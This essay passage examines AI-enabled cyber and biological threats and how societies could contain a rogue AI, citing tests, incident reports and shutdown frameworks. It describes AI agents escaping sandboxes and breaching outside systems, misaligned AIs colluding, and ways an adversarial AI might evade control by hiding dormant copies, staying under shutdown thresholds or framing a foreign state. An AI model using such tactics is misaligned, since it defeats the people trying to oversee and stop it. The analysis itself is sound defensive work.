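Human police have already done something similar. In April 2021 the FBI used a court order to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of American email servers without first asking the owners. The operation worked, but the Justice Department announced it about six weeks after Microsoft had disclosed the attacks, and the operation didn't repair the flaw that had let the hackers in. If an AI spread within hours, police would not have time for that procedure unless a court had approved it in advance.

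Lawmakers could loosen some restrictions on defenders without letting them break into computers. Lee (2025), in *From Asymmetry to Parity*, argues that privacy and AI rules hinder work such as detecting phishing emails and sharing information about threats, and proposes a legal safe harbour that would let defenders use personal data for security under strict safeguards. The law also gives defenders some advantages, since they can openly hire staff, buy computing power and ask the authorities to disconnect a data centre.

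### When the defender becomes the danger

Broader permissions make it more important that the defensive AI is trustworthy. A system deep inside a country's infrastructure is also an excellent target, because an attacker that took it over would gain its access. Nouri therefore wants developers to protect defensive models against tampering as strictly as any other national-security asset.

Using AIs from several companies would reduce dependence on any one company, but the systems might still share a flaw. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Demski worried that even hundreds of companies would train their models with similar methods and data. Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains.

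Davidson saw no reason why misaligned AIs should cooperate only with each other. One of them could report the rest in return for a reward, and courts and contracts make human promises more believable than those of AIs plotting to break the law. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, objected that humans could neither check nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which could betray them once it no longer needed them. Davidson's idea therefore looks more promising for systems only somewhat more capable than people, because human investigators could still understand the evidence these systems gave against each other.

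An AI that obeys its operators perfectly can be dangerous too. *Beyond Defensive Technology* gives the example of a dictator who monitors the internet with models that nobody can trick. Research that makes AI resistant to manipulation is usually good for safety, but here it would protect the dictator from the population. Similarly, a country with excellent shelters might be more willing to start a war, and its rivals might attack before the shelters were ready.

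Cheap weapons make this problem worse because they give governments a reason to concentrate power. Suppose AI lets anyone make a weapon that no defence can stop. If each holder has a 1% chance of using it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one uses it that year is about 10% with ten holders and over 99% with 500. Keeping the number of holders small would reduce the risk, but it requires an authority strong enough to overrule everyone else, and enforcement that becomes more intrusive as the weapon gets cheaper each year.

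*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* goes further, arguing that if many groups controlled AIs that could rapidly improve themselves, whoever attacked first would probably win. The first group to control such an AI would foresee this and try to stop all the others from getting one, even if the attempt was risky. Even a well-intentioned group might do this, out of fear of what less scrupulous people would do.

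The argument depends on the assumption that some cheap weapon will have no adequate defence. Buterin thinks people accept this assumption too easily. He also thinks that if a single dominant AI turned out to be misaligned, there would be no means of correcting it. Kokotajlo agrees that building one dominant AI should not be the only plan, although he thinks offence generally beats defence with AI. He wants states to govern AI development together, under an authority that would be dominant only in roughly the way the UN Security Council is.

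## How defence is faring in computer security and biosecurity

AI already helps both attackers and defenders in computer security and in biology. In both fields, defenders have to find a weakness, develop a fix and get the fix to everyone at risk before an attacker exploits the weakness. A software company can send a patch to a million computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine needs trials, factories and staff to give a million injections.

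### How attackers used AI in 2026

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers use software frameworks that let an AI model run hacking tools by itself. Security testers built such frameworks to look for weaknesses in their clients' networks, but attackers now combine them with cheap open models, or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. Artex, the framework attracting the most attention, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

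The NCSC gives mundane examples of what these agents look for, such as a forgotten key, which is a password that one program uses to log in to another. Such a mistake might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent that checks everything can find it in minutes and use it straight away. Defenders can also replace the key quickly once they know about it, so most of their delay is in finding it.

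None of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC thinks good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen, though that excludes attacks nobody noticed. Today's frameworks are easy to detect, but the agency warns that future ones may not be. David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

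It is harder to tell how much damage the extra attacks have done. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that software makers were discovering far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC announced the marked rise in attacks three weeks later. Both reports could be right, since the attackers were mostly exploiting old mistakes and had little need for newly discovered flaws.

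According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has established how many. A single break-in at a shared supplier can also lead dozens of its customers to file reports.

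### What an agent can do alone

The best evidence of what an AI agent can do without human help comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, AISI's strongest reported result was that Mythos Preview had sometimes completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

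*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model started with a computer on the network but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research department. Each model formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built its own tools. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

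AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection on each machine but no staff or AI to respond to an alarm. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed in a company that watches its network around the clock, but many companies have nobody watching on Sundays. AISI thinks that a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urges all organisations to reconsider their risks.

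AI developers' agents have also broken into outside systems by themselves. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government did not learn of the breach until September, so it could not investigate or repair anything for about three months. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

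None of these cases comes close to a loss of control, but some intrusions now have no person behind them for a government to arrest. Developers are trying to make such behaviour rarer. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's new hacking model tried to escape from isolated environments less often in controlled tests. The model is also better at finding flaws, so each remaining escape could be more serious.

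### Finding flaws faster than people repair them

Defenders got an early advantage in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older model.

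In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In October, it reorganised defenders' access into three tiers. However, experts were still more worried about fixing bugs than about finding them, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026).

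The reason is clearest in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. A model first flags a possible flaw. An outside security firm then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. The maintainers write and publish a fix, which each user then has to install. Among the serious flaws found by Mythos Preview that had a fix by May, the fix took an average of two weeks.

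Anthropic publishes running totals of vulnerability reports and repairs for open-source software. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Total so far | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

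Between the two dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and repaired about 23 flaws a week, so the backlog of reported but unrepaired flaws grew by about 126 a week, much as in the example of the hostile agent that finds 300 flaws while defenders repair 200. At that repair rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived.

The real backlog is probably smaller. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, so some describe flaws that don't exist. Others are duplicates, and repairs always lag behind reports. The share of reported flaws with a repair doubled from 6% to 12%.

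*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, is much more critical and counts only 217 repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck used the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every repair that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. The higher figure is therefore the better estimate of repairs, though neither figure measures how many users have installed them.

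VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is harder to dismiss. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Every false report takes time a volunteer could have spent on a real one. Anthropic now sends unreviewed reports only to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*).

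VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and infers that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them. Nobody knows what attackers would have done without the programme, so the figure cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Organisations that own their code repair it much faster than open-source maintainers do. In the first three weeks of a scanning service for businesses, customers used an ordinary public model to repair over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had repaired by November. A company can order its own programmers to drop other work, but Anthropic can only ask open-source volunteers to do so. More capable models would help by writing repairs as well as reports, but someone still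 has to check that a repair doesn't break anything else.

Maintainers are also getting less time to fix flaws. People who find a flaw have traditionally waited 90 days before publishing the details. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to cut this to 30 days for serious flaws in January 2027. A long wait gives maintainers more time, but it also gives attackers with similar models more time to find the same flaw before users know about it. The shorter wait makes sense if rediscovery is now common, but it will be hardest on projects maintained by a single volunteer.

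### What machine-checked proofs cover

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of software flaws, which repairs would have to remove one at a time. Proofs used to take far too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and the company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse).

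They started with existing tests that feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes. They converted each test into a mathematical statement that the program does not crash on any input up to a certain size. Claude then wrote a proof of the statement, and a separate proof checker verified every step. Users therefore have to trust the checker and the statement, but not Claude's reasoning.

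OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the input size limit as 64 megabytes. There are about 2^512,000,000 possible inputs of that size, so testing could not cover them all. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed.

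A proof of this kind holds against an attacker of any ability, as the one-time pad does, but only within a narrow scope. The proofs cover code for RISC-V processors, which most laptops and servers don't use. They also cover test programs that do one thing at a time, not every program that uses the library. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof applies only to its own model of the software and its own specification. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the difficult part is deciding what to prove.

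A formally verified program can still be insecure. A hospital's login program, for example, could provably never crash and still accept any password. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but is not much reassured by the label "formally verified", because such systems can still have bugs. These proofs also would not have stopped the attacks the NCSC describes, because software that accepts a forgotten key from the wrong person is still working as its programmers intended.

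### Why biological defences take longer

Biological attacks require physical work, which has protected people so far. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent years and a great deal of money on biological weapons without infecting anyone, as far as investigators could tell, before it killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. AI can now supply some of the knowledge such attackers lack. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 answered 44% of practical laboratory questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.

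Knowledge may not be enough, however. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those with only the internet completed the main tasks, so AI made no clear difference. The trial used models from summer 2025, and current ones are much better. Still, it is a reason not to infer what people can do in a laboratory from how well a model answers questions.

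Once an attack has succeeded, the defenders have the slower job. During COVID-19, designing a vaccine took far less time than making and testing it. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose 65 days after the genome was published, and Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, after 326 days. Even an AI that designed a perfect vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. The rest of the time went on making the vaccine, testing it on tens of thousands of people and waiting to see who fell ill.

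Once authorised, COVID-19 vaccines still had to reach people. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimate that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in their first year. Yet at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time from sequencing a pathogen's genome to having a vaccine to 100 days. Even 100 days is long enough for an epidemic to grow very large. If 100 people are infected at the start and the number doubles every week, about two million are infected by the end. If protective measures slow the doubling to every two weeks, the total is about 14,000. Defenders therefore gain a great deal from measures that slow the spread before a vaccine is ready.

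**Screening DNA orders.** Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to screen both their orders and their customers. They estimate that they hold about 80% of the world's DNA-making capacity. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested screening software on more than 70,000 AI-redesigned variants of harmful proteins. The software missed many at first, but after its developers updated it, it caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work. This defence can be improved as quickly as other software can be repaired, but it gives no protection when a supplier doesn't screen.

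**Detection.** The World Health Organization learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, weeks after the first patients fell ill. A disease with late symptoms can spread unnoticed for much longer, as HIV did for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. Testing sewage can reveal an infection before anyone sees a doctor, provided laboratories test for that pathogen. After polio paralysed a man in New York State in 2022, laboratories found the virus in sewage samples collected that spring to monitor COVID-19. The monitoring for unfamiliar sequences that Buterin proposes would cost more than testing for a known pathogen and be less sensitive to rare ones.

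**Protective equipment.** An N95 mask filters out at least 95% of fine test particles, whatever pathogen they carry. The effect on a population depends on how many people wear one, and how well. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck et al., 2022) describes a trial with over 340,000 adults in Bangladesh that increased mask wearing from 13% to 42%. Symptomatic infections fell by about 9%, although most of the masks were surgical or cloth, which protect less well than N95s. Supply is another obstacle. In March 2020, American officials estimated that their stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. Masks keep for years, so a government can solve this problem in advance if it is willing to pay for a large enough stockpile.

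**Air disinfection.** Ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 222 nanometres kills airborne microbes and seems much safer for skin and eyes than older germicidal lamps. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie et al., 2022) found that such lamps cut the level of airborne bacteria by 98%, as much as replacing the air 184 times an hour. Evidence that lamps reduce disease is older and more mixed. During a 1941 measles epidemic in Philadelphia, 13% of susceptible children in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. That is close to the fourfold cut Buterin hopes for from cleaner air. Later trials were disappointing, probably because children also infected each other on school buses and at home.

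Masks, filters and germicidal lamps work without anyone identifying the pathogen first, which makes them the closest equivalent in biology to a software proof that covers every input. But they work only where people install or wear them. Fitting lamps in a country's schools, offices and trains would take years, and AI can do little to speed up the installation.

### What a far more capable attacker would change

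Attackers at or near human level have not overwhelmed computer security, even with AI, and organisations that follow good practice can still stop most of them. This does not show how much their defences can withstand, because attackers choose the easiest route available. In a town where most people leave their doors unlocked, locks would prevent nearly all burglaries, but that would not show how well the locks would work against a locksmith.

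Defenders have also had tools at least as good as the attackers'. The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview searched their code with a stronger model than most criminals could get. A far more capable attacker would reverse this, unless defenders had an equally capable AI they could trust. This year's breach reports and repair counts don't cover that situation.

The AISI results suggest that attackers can improve very quickly. However, once a model succeeds in every run, the test can no longer measure how far its ability exceeds what the network requires. The test also included no defenders opposing the attacker. Meanwhile, proofs of software correctness are getting easier to produce and software owners are repairing many more flaws, so a superintelligence that arrived in ten years might face far better software than one that arrived next year. Pessimists and optimists are both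 extrapolating from a few months of data.

Assessing defence requires less extrapolation in biosecurity than in computer security, because the weakness already exists: remedies take a long time to test, manufacture and deliver. A vaccine takes many months however capable the attacker is, and COVID-19 spread around the world without an attacker. A more capable attacker could make matters worse by releasing several pathogens at once or choosing one that spreads unnoticed, but the argument for preventing biological attacks is strong even for people who doubt that superintelligence is possible.

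In computer security, researchers could narrow the uncertainty by rerunning AISI's network with AI defenders, using a weaker defending model each time. This would show how quickly protection deteriorates as the capability gap grows, at least up to the gap between the best current model and a very poor one. It would not show whether an attacker much more capable than today's best models would use the same kinds of attack.

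## Containing an attack and recovering from it

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped tens of thousands of computers at the shipping company Maersk, including almost every server that kept track of who could log in to the network. One such server, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the malware arrived. Maersk used its data to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while staff used manual processes to keep much of the cargo moving.

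Maersk's defences had failed, but it could still recover. This was partly luck, because a power cut had kept a server in Ghana offline during the attack, and nobody attacked again during the repairs. A more capable adversary would probably have looked for that server.

### Avoid, defend and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) considers what society can do once people have access to a dangerous AI capability. In its framework, someone's use of the capability causes an initial harm, which leads to wider damage. Society can avoid the harmful use, defend against the initial harm or remedy the wider damage.

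A terrorist group might use AI to attack critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Governments can deter some attacks by agreeing to prosecute hackers across borders, and power companies can use AI to find and repair security flaws. If attackers still cut the power, backup generators can keep hospitals running while operators follow rehearsed plans to restart the grid. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by closing switches by hand at the substations, which they could not have done on a grid without manual switches.

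The remedies are much weaker in another of their examples, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI until nobody can oversee them. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as competition authorities step in against companies. But if people have lost control, they can no longer easily remove the AI. Bernardi and colleagues offer the examples to prompt ideas and do not claim that every measure would work.

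It also warns that some damage may become permanent unless someone interrupts it early. Society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they were widely understood, but the harm done in the meantime did not destroy its ability to act.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. Testing matters because organisations often discover that a backup is incomplete only when they try to restore from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends treating current AI harms, such as the cyberthreats that followed Mythos, as practice for larger ones. Defenders would learn a lot about restoring systems this way, but less about restoring them while a much more capable opponent interferes.

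### When a system is already out of control

Most work on loss of control is about preventing it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts after prevention has failed, and separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. A response plan is useful only if recovery is possible. If it isn't, people can help only by acting beforehand to make recovery possible, even if it would still be extremely costly.

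For example, manufacturers could build robots that stop working unless hardware under human control regularly renews their permission to run. Power stations could have a physical shutdown switch that no software can override. These ideas apply Vermeer and Heitzenrater's approach, so they share its weakness against routes that nobody has listed. Gruetzemacher wants experts to compile an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, but doubts that any existing organisation could manage the work.

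Recoverable losses of control can be accidental or adversarial. In an accidental one, no system is trying to escape, but thousands of AI agents might, for example, react to each other so quickly that they exhaust a power supply or a financial market before anyone can intervene. In an adversarial one, the AI works against the people trying to stop it.

Circuit-breakers, which interrupt a system automatically when it crosses a threshold, are suited to accidents. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when their readings leave the safe range. The interruption breaks the feedback, people investigate, and normal operation resumes. An adversary, however, could learn the threshold and stay just below it, or wait for the reset. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends responding to adversaries with measures that escalate in steps, with officials deliberately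 authorising each step and keeping it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

The framework has three classes of severity, which depend on how much infrastructure people have to interrupt:

| Class | Extent of the interruption | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, AI countermeasures |
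| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international response |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

As a rule of thumb, officials should move up a class when the expected damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the stronger measures would cause. A class 2 shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so it makes sense only if the alternative is worse. Automatic circuit-breakers are mostly unsuitable at that level because a false alarm would be a catastrophe.

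Accidents and adversaries would be harder to tell apart in a crisis than on paper. Gruetzemacher doesn't cover how to detect an incident, but acknowledges that distinguishing the two would be very important. Circuit-breakers are also poorly suited to some accidents. If people slowly forget how to run their country's hospitals and power grid without AI, no sudden event would trip the breaker, and tripping it would cut off the only thing still running them.

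Containing an AI by cutting off data centres, networks, robots, factories or electricity stops it from operating freely, but copies of it may survive. An adversarial AI might hide dormant copies on ordinary devices, or try to deceive the people sent to remove it. If people restore everything too early, the incident can start again with a system that has learned from its failure.

Suppose 1,000 copies are hidden, and inspectors have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find them all is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. To have a 90% chance of finding them all, they would need a 99.99% chance of finding each one. Replacing the equipment would be safer than inspecting it, but very expensive, and people without telephones or working shops would press for reconnection every day.

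### How food stocks make a shutdown order credible

A government might have the power to shut down its networks and still not dare to use it. Officials would be weighing a certain disaster against one that might not happen. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is about to cause a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, *e* the chance that a shutdown would prevent it, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. Shutting down reduces the expected loss if

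*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

If the catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the shutdown, and the shutdown would work half the time, officials should wait until *p* exceeds 20%. If backup power and stocks of food and medicine reduced the harm from the shutdown to a quarter, the threshold would fall to 5%. Officials could then act on weaker evidence, and therefore earlier, when the AI has had less time to spread. If acting earlier raised the shutdown's chance of success to 80%, the threshold would fall again, to about 3%.

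This is why Gruetzemacher thinks preparing for blackouts and food shortages would reduce the risk from AI as well as help people through a disaster. An AI planning a takeover would have to expect that leaders were willing to order a shutdown. Food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have studied how to feed people through a global catastrophe. According to Gruetzemacher, however, no state has acted on their findings. Medical supplies and winter heating are also priorities.

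A lower threshold also means more false alarms. If officials shut everything down whenever they put the chance of real danger at 5%, and their estimates were accurate, 19 out of 20 shutdowns would be unnecessary. An adversary could trigger false alarms by staging minor incidents until the public refused another shutdown. It could also attack the food stores first, or wait until they ran low.

Even a credible shutdown order may not deter the kind of system Ord described, because it expects its developer to replace it soon. Still, food and generators are also useful in storms and ordinary blackouts, so a government has reason to buy them even if it isn't convinced that rogue AI is a threat.

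### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States could do at short notice, and without other countries' help, against an AI that had already spread around the world. It considers three options: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialised AI.

A nuclear explosion high above the ground creates an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics. At its peak, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be fairly well protected. Only setting off a real pulse would show for certain how much equipment would fail.

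The strong part of each pulse also covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that hitting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. This would look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear war. The pulses might also harm the defenders more than the AI, if they destroyed the power grid that people depend on while shielded robots kept working.

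Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but no one has a single control that would do it. One possible target is the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States. Even if the root servers were shut down, most lookups would continue for about a day because other computers keep copies of the records. A capable AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without the names, which exist mainly for people's convenience.

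The United States could instead try to make the biggest network companies stop carrying traffic to each other. It would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. Physical disconnection would be more robust, but there are over 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though some would still get through by other routes. Any of these methods would contain the AI without removing it, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

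Specialised AI could be more precise. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread quickly and use up the computing power a rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would find the rogue system and delete it. The hunter would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. But a hunter with enough freedom to win might also escape human control, and strict limits to prevent that might make it lose. Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly to remove an AI that people had already contained, because the tools cannot cut off its power or networks as quickly as direct measures can.

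Vermeer finds specialised AI relatively promising but highly speculative, and concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. Combining them might constrain an AI more than using any one alone, but could still be insufficient. Vermeer recommends planning with partners in advance and strongly emphasises preventing such a crisis.

Vermeer's pessimistic conclusion applies to an extreme case. Vermeer left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, because the study was about worldwide action. Those measures could work much better soon after an escape, while the AI still depends on a few identifiable computers. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI has gained significant resources before anyone notices. They also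 found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response, so officials could lose valuable time deciding whether an incident is an emergency.

### Choosing a response without knowing the attacker

RAND has tested how people might make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and each session took about two hours.

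The four groups had 50 members in all. Seven were current or former senior government officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The government participants came from the defence, foreign affairs, finance and trade departments and the intelligence agencies.

The scenario began after a huge cyberattack had hit cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people were dead in Los Angeles, other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The participants had to recommend a response and steps to prevent another attack. The scenario then jumped forward a week, when investigators had found that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. These agents were now spreading around the world and taking over factories, and the participants had to decide what to do next.

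Their preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily prepare to fight China over Taiwan while asking it for urgent technical cooperation.

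An AI could exploit this by leaving evidence that points to a foreign state. It would not need to fool investigators for long, since a few days of military mobilisation could make cooperation much harder. Real investigations may also take longer than a week. In the Medicare case, the Australian government did not learn of the breach for about three months.

The participants identified some measures that would be sensible whoever was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems the government could shut down, or how to reach all the companies that run them. They also wanted a prepared channel to Beijing, communications that an AI had not compromised, and backups for finance, food and health care.

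They disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want than of what would work. All the participants were advising the American government, and RAND wrote the scenario, including the discovery that an AI was responsible. The exercise did not test whether Chinese officials would cooperate. Still, if experienced officials wanted a detailed response plan and thought the United States had not done the work to produce one, that is worth knowing before a real attack.

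### Plans that fit together

Such plans are scarce partly because everyone benefits from preparation but only those who prepare bear the costs. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that AI companies' safety policies cover when to withhold a dangerous model in much more detail than how developers, cloud providers, power companies and governments would respond together if a safeguard failed. Companies also have a reason to keep their plans vague, since committing publicly to specific triggers limits their freedom to decide later.

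Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha points to experiments in which a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When the players don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. Each player doubts that the others will contribute enough, so paying seems pointless.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An authority would publish scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but fails to improve itself. Each organisation would then file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and which resources it would commit. The authority could discover, for instance, that a cloud company and the developer each expected the other to identify the copies. Organisations might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

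A registry would be useful to an adversary. Mengesha would restrict access to the plans, but a very capable hacker might get them anyway, so the plans should work even if the attacker has read them. A plan to restart a power station by hand may still work in that case, but one that depends on an AI not knowing which data centre will lose power first would fail.

### Survivors, time and an opponent that stops

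Recovery requires survivors, enough time and an opponent that stops attacking. There are quite strong reasons to expect survivors. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet with industrial gases. The researchers could not rule out extinction but judged it immensely difficult to cause, because people are numerous, widely scattered and adaptable. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive.

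An AI would also have to want to cause human extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, hide its plans or persuade people to help, and keep itself running without human maintenance. Each requirement gives people a chance to notice or interfere. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than extinction by AI.

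But Gruetzemacher notes that an irreversible loss of control could leave people oppressed or marginalised indefinitely rather than extinct. The 800,000 survivors could do little if an AI held the power stations, the factories and the weapons. The Incas who held out in the mountains never got their empire back. RAND's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt extinction than to doubt a takeover.

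The need for an opponent that stops is easy to overlook, because most disasters meet it. An earthquake doesn't return to knock down the new hospital. If an adversary keeps breaking things during the repairs, recovery can stall. Suppose that every week people repair a share *r* of the infrastructure that is broken, and the adversary breaks a share *d* of what works. The working share settles at

*r* / (*r* + *d*).

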